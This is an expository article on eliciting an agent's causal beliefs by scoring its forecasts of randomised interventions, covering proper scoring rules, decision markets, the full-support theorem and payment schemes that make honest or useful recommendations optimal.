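# Eliciting an agent's causal beliefs by scoring its predictions of randomised interventions

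## Causal beliefs, interventions and scoring rules

A causal belief is a belief about what would happen if somebody changed something, for example that a higher interest rate would slow inflation or that a December advertising campaign would raise December sales. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe causal inference as the science of the consequences of interventions, and causal beliefs are opinions about those consequences. They can greatly affect people's decisions. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, mention a worker who attributes a low bonus to too little effort, when the real cause is a hostile manager, and so never looks for a better job.

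Elicitation means getting someone to state such beliefs honestly, and preferably in numbers. The *designer* asks the questions and pays for the answers. The *agent*, a person or an artificial system, holds the beliefs that the designer wants to know.

Causal beliefs are harder to test than a weather forecast, which can be checked the next day whatever anyone does. They cover what would happen under each of several alternative actions, only one of which will be taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that must invest in either solar or wind energy. Its expert thinks solar would turn a profit with probability 2/3 and wind with probability 2/5. The company wants both probabilities, but it will make only one of the investments, so it can test only one forecast. One remedy is to ask for a forecast under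 every intervention, carry out one intervention at random, and pay for the accuracy of the matching forecast. This method combines two older ideas, the causal model and the scoring rule.

### Causal models and interventions

Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives the standard definition of a *causal model* as a set of variables, a mechanism for each variable that sets its value from the values of its direct causes, and a probability distribution over outside influences that the model leaves unexplained. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, use the same kind of model and write each mechanism as a function. If no variable causes itself, directly or through other variables, the functions and the outside influences determine the value of every variable.

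The mechanisms look like equations, but they also have a direction. Suppose that the severity of a symptom is y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease and u collects all other influences. In Pearl's reading, the mechanism determines y from x and u. Algebra permits the rearrangement x = (y − u)/β, but this doesn't mean that the symptom produces the disease. A *causal graph* records the direction with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The missing arrows carry most of the information, because an arrow from X to Y means only that X may influence Y to some degree, while a missing arrow means that X has no direct influence on Y.

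An *intervention*, written do(X=x), sets X to the value x from outside. In the model, this replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged, so X no longer depends on its usual causes. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example of the American draft lottery, which the economist Joshua Angrist used to measure the effects of military service. Social background normally influences who joins the army. The lottery removed that influence for the men it picked, so it came close to an intervention on service.

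### Two models that fit the same data

Let X and Y be variables that each take the value 0 or 1. For example, X could indicate whether a person exercises on a given day, and Y whether that person sleeps well.

In model M1, X causes Y. A fair coin sets X, so P(X=1) = 0.5. Y then copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value, so P(Y=1) is 0.8 if X=1 and 0.2 if X=0. In model M2, Y causes X. A fair coin sets Y, and X then copies Y with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value.

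Multiplication gives the probability of each combination. In M1, X and Y are both 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, while X=1, Y=0 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The other two cases work out the same way. M2 uses the same factors with X and Y swapped, and because the numbers are symmetrical, the products are the same.

| Quantity | M1 (X causes Y) | M2 (Y causes X) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of (X,Y) = (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0) | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 |
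| P(Y=1) on days when one sees X=1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(Y=1) under do(X=1) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| P(Y=1) under do(X=0) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| P(X=1) under do(Y=1) | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The entries for interventions follow from Pearl's truncated factorisation. In a model without causal loops, and with outside influences that are independent of one another, the probability of any combination of values is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. The intervention do(X=1) removes the factor for X, sets X to 1 in the remaining factors, and changes nothing else. In M1 the product is P(x)P(y|x), so removing P(x) leaves P(y|X=1), which is 0.8 for Y=1. In M2 the product is P(y)P(x|y), so removing P(x|y) leaves P(y), which is 0.5 for Y=1. So if M1 is right, 80 per cent of people would sleep well if everybody were made to exercise. If M2 is right, making everybody exercise would not change anybody's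 sleep, because sleeping well causes people to exercise and not the other way round.

This is the difference between seeing and doing. Observing X=1 tells you something about Y in both models, but setting X=1 changes Y only in M1. A *conditional forecast* gives the probabilities of outcomes given that an action is observed, whatever the reason it was taken. An *effect forecast* gives their probabilities under an intervention. Believers in M1 and M2 give the same conditional forecast for Y, 0.8, but different effect forecasts.

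The example's result does not depend on its symmetrical numbers. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues showing that, for almost all causal models, observational data leave the probabilities under interventions undetermined. More data of the same kind would not help. Pearl makes the point in terms of Bayesian statistics. A prior opinion about an ordinary statistical parameter tends to matter less as the sample grows, but a prior opinion about what causes what continues to matter at any sample size. Someone who already knows the graph, and knows that the outside influences are independent, can compute every effect from observational data, but that knowledge is itself causal.

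Two agents can therefore observe the same million days, agree on every frequency, and still disagree about what exercise does. Paying them to predict more days of the same sort would never reveal this disagreement, so the designer has to ask about interventions.

Ambuehl and colleagues sort the existing methods for eliciting causal beliefs into numbers, words and pictures. Asking the agent to draw its causal graph is quick, but it assumes that the agent's beliefs have the form of a graph, and drawings in their usual form cannot express uncertainty between graphs. Forecasts of effects can. For example, an agent that gives M1 and M2 equal chances can answer 0.65 for P(Y=1) under do(X=1), halfway between 0.8 and 0.5. When the agent is to be paid for its answers, a more important advantage is that a designer can check and reward a forecast, because people can observe outcomes but not the arrows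 of a graph. However, the list of effects needed to describe a causal model in full soon becomes unmanageably long as variables are added.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Suppose the agent reports a probability r that Y = 1, and the designer then observes the value y of Y, either 0 or 1. A *scoring rule* is a formula S(r, y) for the agent's payment. If the agent's own probability is p, its expected payment is p·S(r, 1) + (1 − p)·S(r, 0). The rule is *strictly proper* if, for every p, only r = p maximises this expected payment.

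Some plausible scoring rules are not strictly proper. A linear rule pays r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not, where r is the probability the agent reports. An agent that believes the probability is 0.8 expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it reports honestly, but 0.8 if it reports certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against this rule for such reasons, despite its intuitive appeal. Chen and colleagues remark that paying five dollars regardless of the report is proper, because the agent can't earn more by lying, but not strictly proper, because it earns just as much if it does.

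The oldest rule that works comes from weather forecasting. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and in 1950 he proposed the quadratic one. John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp, gave the general idea its first clear statement in 1956. Many authors treat the score as a penalty to be kept small. Written as a reward, the quadratic score is

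S(r, y) = 1 − (y − r)².

An agent that believes p and reports r expects to lose (1 − r)² with probability p and r² with probability 1 − p. Together these come to

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The first term on the right, p(1 − p), comes from the agent's own uncertainty and does not depend on the report r. The second is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. So an agent that believes p but reports r increases its expected loss by exactly (r − p)².

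If the designer asks an agent who believes M1 about Y under do(X=1), the agent's honest report is 0.8, which has an expected score of 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. Reporting 0.5, as a believer in M2 would, lowers the expected score by 0.3² = 0.09, to 0.75. Reporting 0.7 lowers it by only 0.01. The designer can increase these losses by multiplying all scores by a constant greater than 1, which doesn't change the best report.

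The quadratic score belongs to a large family, and one formula describes all of it. Leonard Savage published the characterisation in 1971, building on McCarthy, and Gneiting and Raftery gave it a rigorous form. For an event that either happens or does not, and setting aside some technicalities about infinite scores, a rule is strictly proper exactly when

S(r, y) = G(r) + G′(r)(y − r)

for some strictly convex function G, that is, one whose graph curves upwards throughout. G′(r) is the slope at r, or, where the graph has a kink, the slope of any line that touches it there from below.

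If p replaces y, the right-hand side becomes the agent's expected score, which is also the height at p of the tangent to the graph of G at r. Because the graph curves upwards, the tangent lies below it everywhere except at the point of contact. The agent therefore does best by choosing the tangent at p, which means reporting p, and its expected score is then G(p). The vertical gap at p between the graph and the tangent at r is the expected score the agent loses by reporting r instead of p. For the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) and the gap is (r − p)². Another choice of G yields the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. This score has no lower bound, so an agent that gives probability zero to something that then occurs loses an infinite amount.

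All of this assumes that the agent wants only to maximise its expected score. Two further conditions matter for causal questions. First, the designer has to see the outcome, because, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes, a proper scoring rule takes the true outcome as an input. A forecast for do(X=1) can therefore be scored only if somebody sets X to 1. Second, the report must not influence which event the designer scores, because an honest agent's expected score, G(p), varies with p. If the agent is certain of the outcome under one intervention and at even odds about the outcome under another, it expects a score of 1 from the first and 0.75 from the second, so it would misreport its beliefs to get the designer to choose the first.

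### What the agent believes and what is true

In their 2005 review of elicitation methods, the statisticians Garthwaite, Kadane and O'Hagan call an elicitation successful if it faithfully represents the agent's opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. Suppose the agent believes M1 but the world works as in M2. Under do(X=1), the agent reports a probability of 0.8 for Y=1 and expects to score 0.84. Y=1 actually occurs half the time, so the agent's average score over many such trials would be 0.66, whereas a report of 0.5 would have scored 0.75. The agent has forecast badly, but the elicitation has succeeded because the designer has learned exactly what the agent believes.

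Sometimes a designer wants to measure a false belief. Ambuehl and Huang (2026), in *Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions*, registered an experiment in which 1,080 participants see computer-generated systems of three binary variables and report which variables they think affect which. In some of these systems, an action A and an outcome Y both influence a third variable X, but A has no effect on Y. According to the *Analysis Plan for “Models of Causal Belief Systems and Misperceptions”*, the screen displays the values in the order A, X, Y to suggest that A affects Y through X. For the purposes of elicitation, a participant who believes this and reports a positive effect has answered correctly, because the report matches the belief.

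The two aims also require different numbers of trials. One trial is enough to elicit an honest forecast, because the agent responds to the incentive before the outcome is known. But one trial gives little evidence about whether M1 or M2 is true. If the designer sets X to 1 and observes Y=1, the odds shift towards M1 by a factor of only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A designer who can run a few dozen randomised trials can estimate the effect without consulting anyone. Causal elicitation is worthwhile when trials are few or expensive, or when the agent's beliefs are themselves the object of study.

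### Three approaches

In the most direct approach, described earlier, the designer picks the intervention at random and pays according to how well the forecast for that intervention scores. As in the solar and wind example, this can force a company to make the investment its own expert advises against.

A designer who finds that unacceptable can ask the expert for less information and act on the report. Chen and colleagues study a version in which the expert only recommends an action and the company takes it. The company doesn't need a lottery, but it no longer learns the expert's full set of forecasts of the actions' effects.

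Halpern and Piermont infer causal beliefs from choices rather than forecasts. They show that if an agent's preferences between interventions satisfy certain axioms, one can represent the agent as maximising expected utility in some causal model, and they identify when that model is unique.

The approaches differ in what the designer must be willing to carry out, how much the agent must disclose, and what they assume the agent wants. A forecaster rewarded by score should ideally not care whether Y happens, but inferring beliefs from an agent's choices requires the agent to have preferences about outcomes. Other disputes apply to all the approaches, including whether a forecast conditional on the designer's own choice measures an effect or only a correlation, and how far truthful answers narrow down the causal model behind them. The hardest cases involve interventions that nobody can carry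 out.

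## First approach: draw the intervention at random and score the forecast

A designer who wants to know what an agent believes about every intervention on a list can randomly choose which one to carry out. The protocol has six steps.

1. The designer publishes the interventions and the chance q_i of each, with the chances adding up to 1.
2. The agent states a forecast for every intervention. In the simplest case this is a single number r_i, the probability that some outcome occurs.
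3. A chance device, such as a die or a public random-number generator, picks one intervention.
4. The designer carries it out.
5. The designer observes whether the outcome occurs.
6. The designer pays the agent the score of the matching forecast and ignores the others.

The draw must be independent of everything else that affects the outcome. The intervention then comes from outside, as do(X=x) requires, and the designer observes an outcome under that intervention. A draw that depended on the designer's private information would not guarantee this.

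The designer needs little else. It doesn't need its own causal model or a second expert to check the agent against.

### Fixed chances

Let p_i be the agent's own probability for the outcome under intervention i. On the quadratic score, an agent that reports r_i instead of p_i lowers its expected score by (r_i − p_i)² if intervention i comes up, which happens with probability q_i. The expected cost of misreporting is therefore

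q_1(r_1 − p_1)² + … + q_n(r_n − p_n)² = Σ q_i(r_i − p_i)².

No term in this sum can be negative. If every q_i is positive, the sum is zero only when r_i = p_i for every intervention. If some q_j is zero, the term for j is zero whatever the agent reports, so the agent can report any number for j without raising its expected loss. The truth is therefore always a best report, and it is the only one exactly when every intervention on the list has a positive chance, a condition called *full support*. The same proof works for any other strictly proper score, with that score's expected loss in place of the square.

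Suppose the agent believes M1, in which exercise causes good sleep, but considers answering as if it believed M2. The designer will either make people exercise, do(X=1), or make them sleep well, do(Y=1), with probability 0.5 each, and will score the agent's forecast for the other variable. Under do(X=1), the agent believes the probability of good sleep is 0.8 but would report 0.5. Under do(Y=1), it believes the probability of exercise is 0.5 but would report 0.8. Each report is off by 0.3, and the expected loss is the square of that error, so pretending lowers the agent's expected score by 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09, from 0.795 to 0.705.

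The incentive to report honestly is weak for interventions that are unlikely to be drawn. If do(Y=1) had only a 0.02 chance of being drawn, an agent that lied about that intervention alone would lose 0.02 × 0.09 = 0.0018 on average. If the top score paid $100, this would be 18 cents, which may not be enough to make anyone think hard about the question.

Fixed chances have another drawback for a designer with a decision to make, though not for a researcher who only wants to know the agent's beliefs. A company choosing between solar and wind would have to toss a coin whatever its expert told it. It would much rather hear the forecasts first and then favour the better investment.

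### When the forecasts affect the choice

A *decision rule* is how the designer turns forecasts into a choice of action, or into a probability for each action. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed one called decision markets. Each possible action has its own prediction market, which forecasts the outcome if that action is taken. The designer takes the action with the best forecast and voids the other markets, so nobody wins or loses anything in them. In the markets considered here, agents arrive one after another, and each may revise the current forecast. An agent is paid the score of its new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, so it earns money for improving the forecast and loses money for making it worse.

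Chen and colleagues use the solar and wind example to show how this goes wrong. The standing forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last agent to arrive agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the agent reports this honestly, the company chooses wind and voids the solar market. The agent earns nothing, because it improved only the solar forecast.

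Suppose instead that the agent reports its true belief of 1/3 for solar but falsely reports 0 for wind. The company now chooses solar, and the agent's expected gain from correcting the solar forecast from 2/3 to 1/3 is 2/9. (This version of the quadratic score counts the squared error once for profit and once for loss, so the correction is worth 2 × (1/3)².) The agent is not penalised for lying about wind, because the company never tests that forecast. However, the company has made the investment that its best-informed adviser considers worse.

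Such errors can also last. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, discuss an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm, the computer scientists who first analysed the problem. The current forecasts for two actions are 0.8 and 0.3. An agent agrees with the first but believes the second should be 0.75. It reports 0.81 for the second action, just enough to make the designer switch to it. A later agent with the same beliefs gains nothing by correcting 0.81 to 0.75, because the correction would send the designer back to the first action, whose forecast it already agrees with.

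The agent can still gain by lying when the company chooses by lottery. Suppose the company invests in the source with the better forecast with probability 0.9 and in the other with probability 0.1, and still pays only for the forecast it tests. An honest agent now expects 0.1 × 2/9, or about 0.02. A liar expects 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.2 from solar. There is also a 0.1 chance that the company picks wind, where reporting zero instead of 2/5 lowers the liar's expected payment by 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32. Its total is 0.2 − 0.032, or about 0.17. Every action now has a positive chance, but the agent can still shift the chances towards the forecast on which it expects to earn most.

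### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

The remedy is to divide each score by the probability with which the lottery picked the action. If action a had chance q_a and outcome y follows, the agent receives

S(r_a, y) / q_a.

The agent expects to receive this amount with probability q_a, so q_a both multiplies and divides the score in its expected payment and cancels out. The expected payment is then the sum of the expected scores for all the actions, as if the designer could test each one separately. The agent may still be able to influence the probabilities, but it gains nothing by doing so. Under the quadratic score defined earlier, misreporting lowers the expected payment by Σ (r_a − p_a)², which does not depend on q_a.

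In the solar and wind example, the honest agent now expects the full 2/9 for its correction, even though the company will probably choose wind. The liar expects to gain the same 2/9 on solar but lose 0.32 on wind, however unlikely the company is to invest in wind.

| Decision and payment rule | Honest report | Claim that wind has no chance |
|---|---|---|
| Take the best forecast, void the other market | 0 | 0.22 |
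| 90/10 lottery, score not divided | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 90/10 lottery, score divided by the chance | 0.22 | −0.10 |

Chen and colleagues compare the designer to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If some questions are more likely to be marked than others, students will concentrate on those. They will prepare evenly only if every question has some chance of being marked and the assistant divides the mark by the probability of choosing that question.

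The agent doesn't need to know the chances in advance, because they cancel out of its calculation. It only has to trust that none of them will be zero. So the designer can read the forecasts first, then choose any lottery that gives every action a nonzero chance, and divide the score by the chance of the action drawn. The preferred action's chance can be arbitrarily close to 1, but not equal to 1.

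### The full-support theorem

Chen and colleagues also establish which combinations of decision rule and payment rule work. They call a pair strictly proper if it meets two conditions: an agent's expected score for a given report does not depend on the chances of the actions, and the honest report is the only one that maximises it. Their characterisation theorem states that a pair is strictly proper if and only if the decision rule has full support and the payment has the form

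G(R) − G′(R)·R + G′(R)_{a,y} / q_a,

where R is the whole table of forecasts, with a row for each action and a column for each outcome, and G is a strictly convex function of that table with a slope (more exactly, a subgradient) everywhere. G′(R) is the table of slopes, G′(R)·R multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products, and G′(R)_{a,y} is the entry for the action taken and the outcome observed. This is Savage's formula for ordinary scoring rules, extended to a table, with the chance q_a dividing the one term that depends on what happened. The simple rule S/q_a is the special case in which the first two terms cancel.

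To prove that full support is necessary, suppose that some set of forecasts would lead the designer to give wind no chance of being chosen, and compare two agents whose beliefs differ only about wind. Any given report then has the same expected payment for both agents, so the same report is best for both. That report can't be honest for both, because their beliefs differ. A designer who always takes the action with the best forecast gives every other action zero chance, and so cannot have a strictly proper pair.

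The condition that an agent's expected score must not depend on the lottery's chances matters when several agents revise the same forecast. Chen and Kash describe a lottery and a score that make honesty optimal for a single agent but fail in a market. The lottery picks each of two actions in proportion to its forecast chance of success. If the standing forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7, an agent who believes exactly those numbers does best by changing both to 0.75 rather than leaving them alone, with an expected gain of 0.005. The designer then can't tell which action is better, and no later agent with the same beliefs has a reason to undo the change.

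With a single agent, the designer does not quite need full support. In the lottery just described, an action has zero chance if the agent reports that it cannot succeed, and honesty is still optimal. But Chen and colleagues show that such exceptions are rare, in the sense that any report that rules out an action is arbitrarily close to one that leaves every action possible. They doubt that the exceptions have any practical use.

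### What the lottery costs

The designer must sometimes take an action that it has good reason to think is worse. The average loss may be small. If solar has a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5, a company that chooses wind instead of solar 2 per cent of the time lowers its chance of profit by 0.02 × (2/3 − 2/5), about half a percentage point. But a small average loss is not very reassuring to a company that invests only once, or to a designer for whom one of the actions would be a disaster.

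Credibility is a harder problem. The company will already have the forecasts when it makes the draw, and if wind comes up it will want to draw again. Chen, Kash and colleagues concede this point in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011). Their example is a project manager who must risk hiring the slower of two software developers, which they call "simply not credible behavior". An agent that expects the designer not to honour the lottery will treat wind's chance as zero, so it will have no reason to be honest about wind. The designer would probably have to give somebody else both the draw and the duty to act on it.

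Dividing by small chances also produces large but rare payments. Dividing by a 2 per cent chance multiplies the score by 50. The expert who honestly reports 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind has scores between 0 and 1 before the division. If the company invests in solar, as it does 98 per cent of the time, the expert receives 0.91 after a profit and 0.57 after a loss. If it invests in wind, the expert receives 32 after a profit and 42 after a loss. The average payment is about 1.5, and about half of that comes from the 2 per cent of cases in which the company makes the unwanted investment in wind. The designer can turn these rare prizes into rare fines by paying a fixed fee and deducting the squared error divided by the chance. This keeps the incentive to be honest the same, but an honest expert has to accept a small chance of losing 8 or 18.

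Chen and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. In a strictly proper decision market, the designer's worst-case loss has no upper limit if the probability of any action can come arbitrarily close to zero. The designer's expected payment to the agents doesn't depend on the decision rule, so making an unwanted action less likely increases the largest payment the designer might have to make but not the average payment.

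They then work out the best lottery for a designer with a limited budget. The payment for an action is divided by that action's probability, so the smallest chance the designer can afford to give it is the largest possible payment before that division, divided by the budget. All the remaining probability goes to the action the designer prefers. Suppose a company could owe up to $1,000, before the division, on either solar or wind. With a budget of $50,000, each must have a chance of at least 2 per cent, so the favourite gets 98 per cent. With $5,000, the minimum is 20 per cent and the favourite gets 80 per cent. With less than $2,000, the minimum chances add up to more than 1, so the company can't afford any lottery.

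A designer can also save money by shrinking all the scores, but this weakens the incentive to be honest. If the designer can never pay more than $5,000 and wants each intervention to have at least a 2 per cent chance of being drawn, the top score before dividing by that chance is $100. An agent that misstates one probability by 0.1 then loses $1 on average.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, try to avoid these drawbacks by scoring forecasts against a proxy for the outcome. In their basic version, the agents forecast a private signal that the designer has about the actions. The designer can check these forecasts without taking any action, so it is free to take the best one. In their simulations the signal is right two times out of three. An agent that gives an action a chance p of success should therefore give a favourable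 signal a probability of (2/3)p + (1/3)(1 − p), or (1 + p)/3. An error in p moves this forecast by only a third as much, so it lowers the expected quadratic score by only a ninth as much. To infer the agent's belief about an action's effect from its forecast of the signal, the designer must also know, or learn over many rounds, how the signal relates to what the action would do.

### Markets in tradable securities

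Most people who bet on forecasts buy and sell shares rather than submit tables of probabilities. In an ordinary prediction market, a share pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of $0.30 suggests a probability of about 30 per cent. The trader pays when buying the share and can't lose more than the purchase price. In a market that runs directly on scores, the designer has to collect money afterwards from everyone who made the forecast worse.

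Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, work out what a share must pay when the forecasts affect the choice of action. Each share belongs to one action and one outcome. It pays 1/q_a if the designer takes action a and the outcome occurs, and nothing otherwise, where q_a is the probability that the designer takes action a. They prove that 1/q_a is the payout that gives traders the same expected profit as the corresponding score-based market. Unlike in Hanson's original proposal, traders get no refund on shares in actions the designer doesn't take.

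The expected profits are equal, but the risks differ. One of their examples has two actions, each with two possible outcomes and initial forecasts of 50 per cent. A trader spends about $2.05 on two shares in an outcome of the first action and one share in an outcome of the second, which raises the forecasts to 88 and 73 per cent. If the first action has a 2 per cent chance of being drawn, the maximum losses are as follows.

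| Type of market | Most the trader can lose | Most the designer can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Scores divided by the chance | $71.70 | $28.30 |
| Shares that pay 1/q_a | $2.05 | $97.95 |

In an ordinary prediction market, somebody who buys one share of every possible outcome pays $1 and is certain to get $1 back. In a decision market, the same bundle for an action with a 2 per cent chance of being chosen costs $1 and pays $50 one time in fifty. Buying such bundles doesn't change the prices, so a trader can buy thousands of them without expressing any opinion about the outcome. This adds to the designer's risk, because its worst-case loss has no limit that it could know in advance, even if it gives every action at least a 2 per cent chance. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, calls this an inevitable trade-off in practice.

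Wang and Pfeiffer show that the designer can pass the risk to others. If traders only sell shares to the designer and never buy them, the designer's maximum loss is known in advance and the traders carry the open-ended liability. Alternatively, outside insurers can take over the lottery tickets for a premium equal to the tickets' expected cost. This would let the designer choose its preferred action with probability very close to 1 and still have a predictable worst case, though the traders or insurers must be able to make the rare large payment.

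### A decision market for replications

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used the scheme to choose which published experiments to repeat. In their market, 162 researchers traded on whether the results of 41 social science studies would replicate. Each trader started with 100 tokens, worth $50. The organisers announced that they would repeat the 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest, plus 2 of the remaining 17 chosen at random.

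Picking two studies at random from the middle group gave every study a positive chance of being selected for replication. Each study in that group had a 2/17 chance, so a correct share in one of the two selected paid 17/2 = 8.5 tokens. Studies in the top and bottom groups were certain to be selected, so a correct share in one of them paid one token.

The prices predicted the results somewhat. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 10 replicated, compared with 4 of the 12 with the lowest. The correlation between price and result over all 26 replications was about 0.5. However, Holzmeister and colleagues had also surveyed the traders beforehand about their probabilities, without paying for accuracy, and the average answers correlated with the results almost as well, at 0.48. The project shows that a research team can run such a lottery and honour it. It doesn't show that the random picks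 made anyone more honest, because there was no comparison market without them.

It was also an easy case. The team had the resources to carry out 26 of its 41 possible actions, so the lottery added only two replications that the team might not otherwise have chosen. And repeating a study doesn't change whether the original finding is sound, whereas a company can learn about wind only by building a wind farm and giving up solar.

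### The case that the cost is acceptable

The lottery lowers the solar and wind company's chance of profit by half a percentage point compared with perfect use of honest advice. Always choosing solar gives a 66.7 per cent chance of profit, and choosing it 98 per cent of the time gives 66.1. A company with no advice might as well toss a coin, which gives 53.3 per cent. The lottery therefore preserves 96 per cent of the gain from the expert's knowledge. A designer who would have run a randomised trial anyway loses nothing extra by using the lottery.

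Hanson defends randomisation along similar lines in the blog post *Decision Selection Bias*. In one version, the designer rolls two dice. If both show a one, a 1 in 36 chance, it tosses a coin to decide whether to change the policy, and it scores only the forecasts for that case. Otherwise it can follow the forecasts. The lottery therefore selects the unwanted option only once in 72 times. Because the coin's chances are fixed, no report can influence which forecast is scored, and the simple proof for fixed chances applies with q = 1/72 for each option. However, the designer has to multiply the scores by 72 to reward honesty as much as it would by testing both options.

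Hanson admits that random decisions seem harmful, but argues that randomly failing to make a change one wanted does much less harm than randomly making a change one had rejected. He therefore suggests that an organisation randomly reject about 5 per cent of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted. This should give good forecasts of what happens without the change.

The saving comes from giving up full support. A proposal with an unfavourable forecast still has no chance of adoption, so nobody tests that forecast. An agent can therefore get a good proposal rejected by wrongly predicting that it would do harm, without being penalised for the error.

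## Second approach: act on the report and ask for less

If a hospital's adviser says that a treatment will probably kill the patient, the hospital won't give it just to test the forecast. A designer in this position wants to take the best action every time. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds two practical objections to the lottery. First, the designer must know its exact probability of taking each action, and people often don't know their own probabilities. Second, if the agent is a machine-learning model, actions with tiny probabilities supply usable training data only after an enormous number of rounds.

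Alternatively, the designer can always take the action that looks best according to the agent's forecasts or recommendation, and accept that it will learn less about what the agent believes.

### The limit on deterministic choices

A decision rule is deterministic if the same forecasts always lead to the same action. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm proved that under such a rule, no payment scheme can always make honest forecasts for every action strictly better for the agent than any other report. This holds however the payment depends on the forecasts, the action taken and the outcome.

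A counting argument shows why. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, and an agent gives each one a 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 chance of success. There are nine possible pairs of beliefs, and the decision rule assigns A or B to each pair. The rule must assign one of the actions, say A, to at least five pairs. Since there are only three possible beliefs about A, at least two of those pairs must contain the same belief about A and differ only in the belief about B, for example (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.5).

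Suppose one agent holds the first pair of beliefs and another holds the second. The designer takes A whichever pair an agent reports, and both agents give A the same chance of success. Each report is therefore worth the same to both agents, as in the proof that full support is necessary, so the honest report can't be the only best one for both. With n actions there are 3ⁿ possible tables of beliefs, and the rule could avoid this problem for at most 3n of them, so the gap grows with n.

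A designer can therefore achieve at most a weaker property, which Othman and Sandholm call *quasi-strict* properness. The agent's best reports always lead the designer to the action the agent considers best and give that action's true probability of success. Their forecasts for the other actions can be wrong without lowering the agent's expected score.

### Why ordinary scores favour predictable actions

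The usual scoring rules fail even this weaker test. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the agent believes that one action succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.25. The designer takes whichever has the higher forecast. The score is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened. An honest agent gets the first action taken and expects 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70. If it instead claims that the first action has only a 0.2 chance, the designer takes the second. The agent has told the truth about that one, and expects

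1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756.

The lie raises the agent's expected score and halves the designer's chance of success.

Hudson describes an intensive care unit in which a certain type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it. Under the quadratic score, an honest forecaster expects to score 0.84 if the unit gives extra care and 0.91 if it doesn't, because death without extra care is easier to predict than survival with it. The forecaster therefore maximises its expected score by saying that extra care would raise mortality above 90 per cent.

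Both scores in these examples are symmetric, which means they treat success and failure alike. An honest agent's expected score, G(p), is therefore the same for p as for 1 − p, and the same for certain failure as for certain success. G also curves upwards, so it is lowest at p = 0.5, when the action is as likely to fail as to succeed. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric score is quasi-strictly proper for a designer who always takes the action with the best forecast.

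### Paying more for success

Their remedy is to give up the symmetry. If the designer takes an action for which the agent reported r, it pays 1 − (1 − r)² if the action succeeds and −r² if it fails. This is the quadratic score used earlier, with one unit deducted for failure. An agent that believes the action's chance of success is p expects

p(2r − r²) − (1 − p)r² = 2pr − r² = p² − (r − p)².

For any action, the agent does best by reporting r = p, which yields p². Because p² rises with p, the agent scores highest when the designer takes the action with the highest chance of success. In the example, honesty now yields 0.25 and the lie only 0.0625.

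| Score | Honest report, better action taken | Lie, worse action taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + logarithm | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Quadratic | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Quadratic, less 1 for failure | 0.25 | 0.06 |

Any function G that curves upwards and rises throughout would work as well as p². Chen and colleagues extend the result to other design goals and to more than two outcomes. They show that a payment can make an expert recommend the designer's preferred action if and only if some convex function of the outcome probabilities ranks the actions as the designer does. This condition is necessary because the expert's best expected payment is always a convex function of its beliefs.

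A designer that maximises expected profit meets the condition. A sports league choosing a handicap to make a match as even as possible does not, because its ideal is a 0.5 chance for each side, and a convex function on the line from 0 to 1 can't peak in the middle. No matter how the league pays its expert, the expert would expect to earn at least as much if one particular side were certain to win as if the match were even.

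### Shares in the project

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out every payment that makes it optimal for an expert to recommend the best action and forecast its result honestly. They show that these all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the designer's project. A share pays, for example, one dollar per unit of utility the designer obtains. An expert who holds any positive number of shares wants the project to go well and so recommends the best action.

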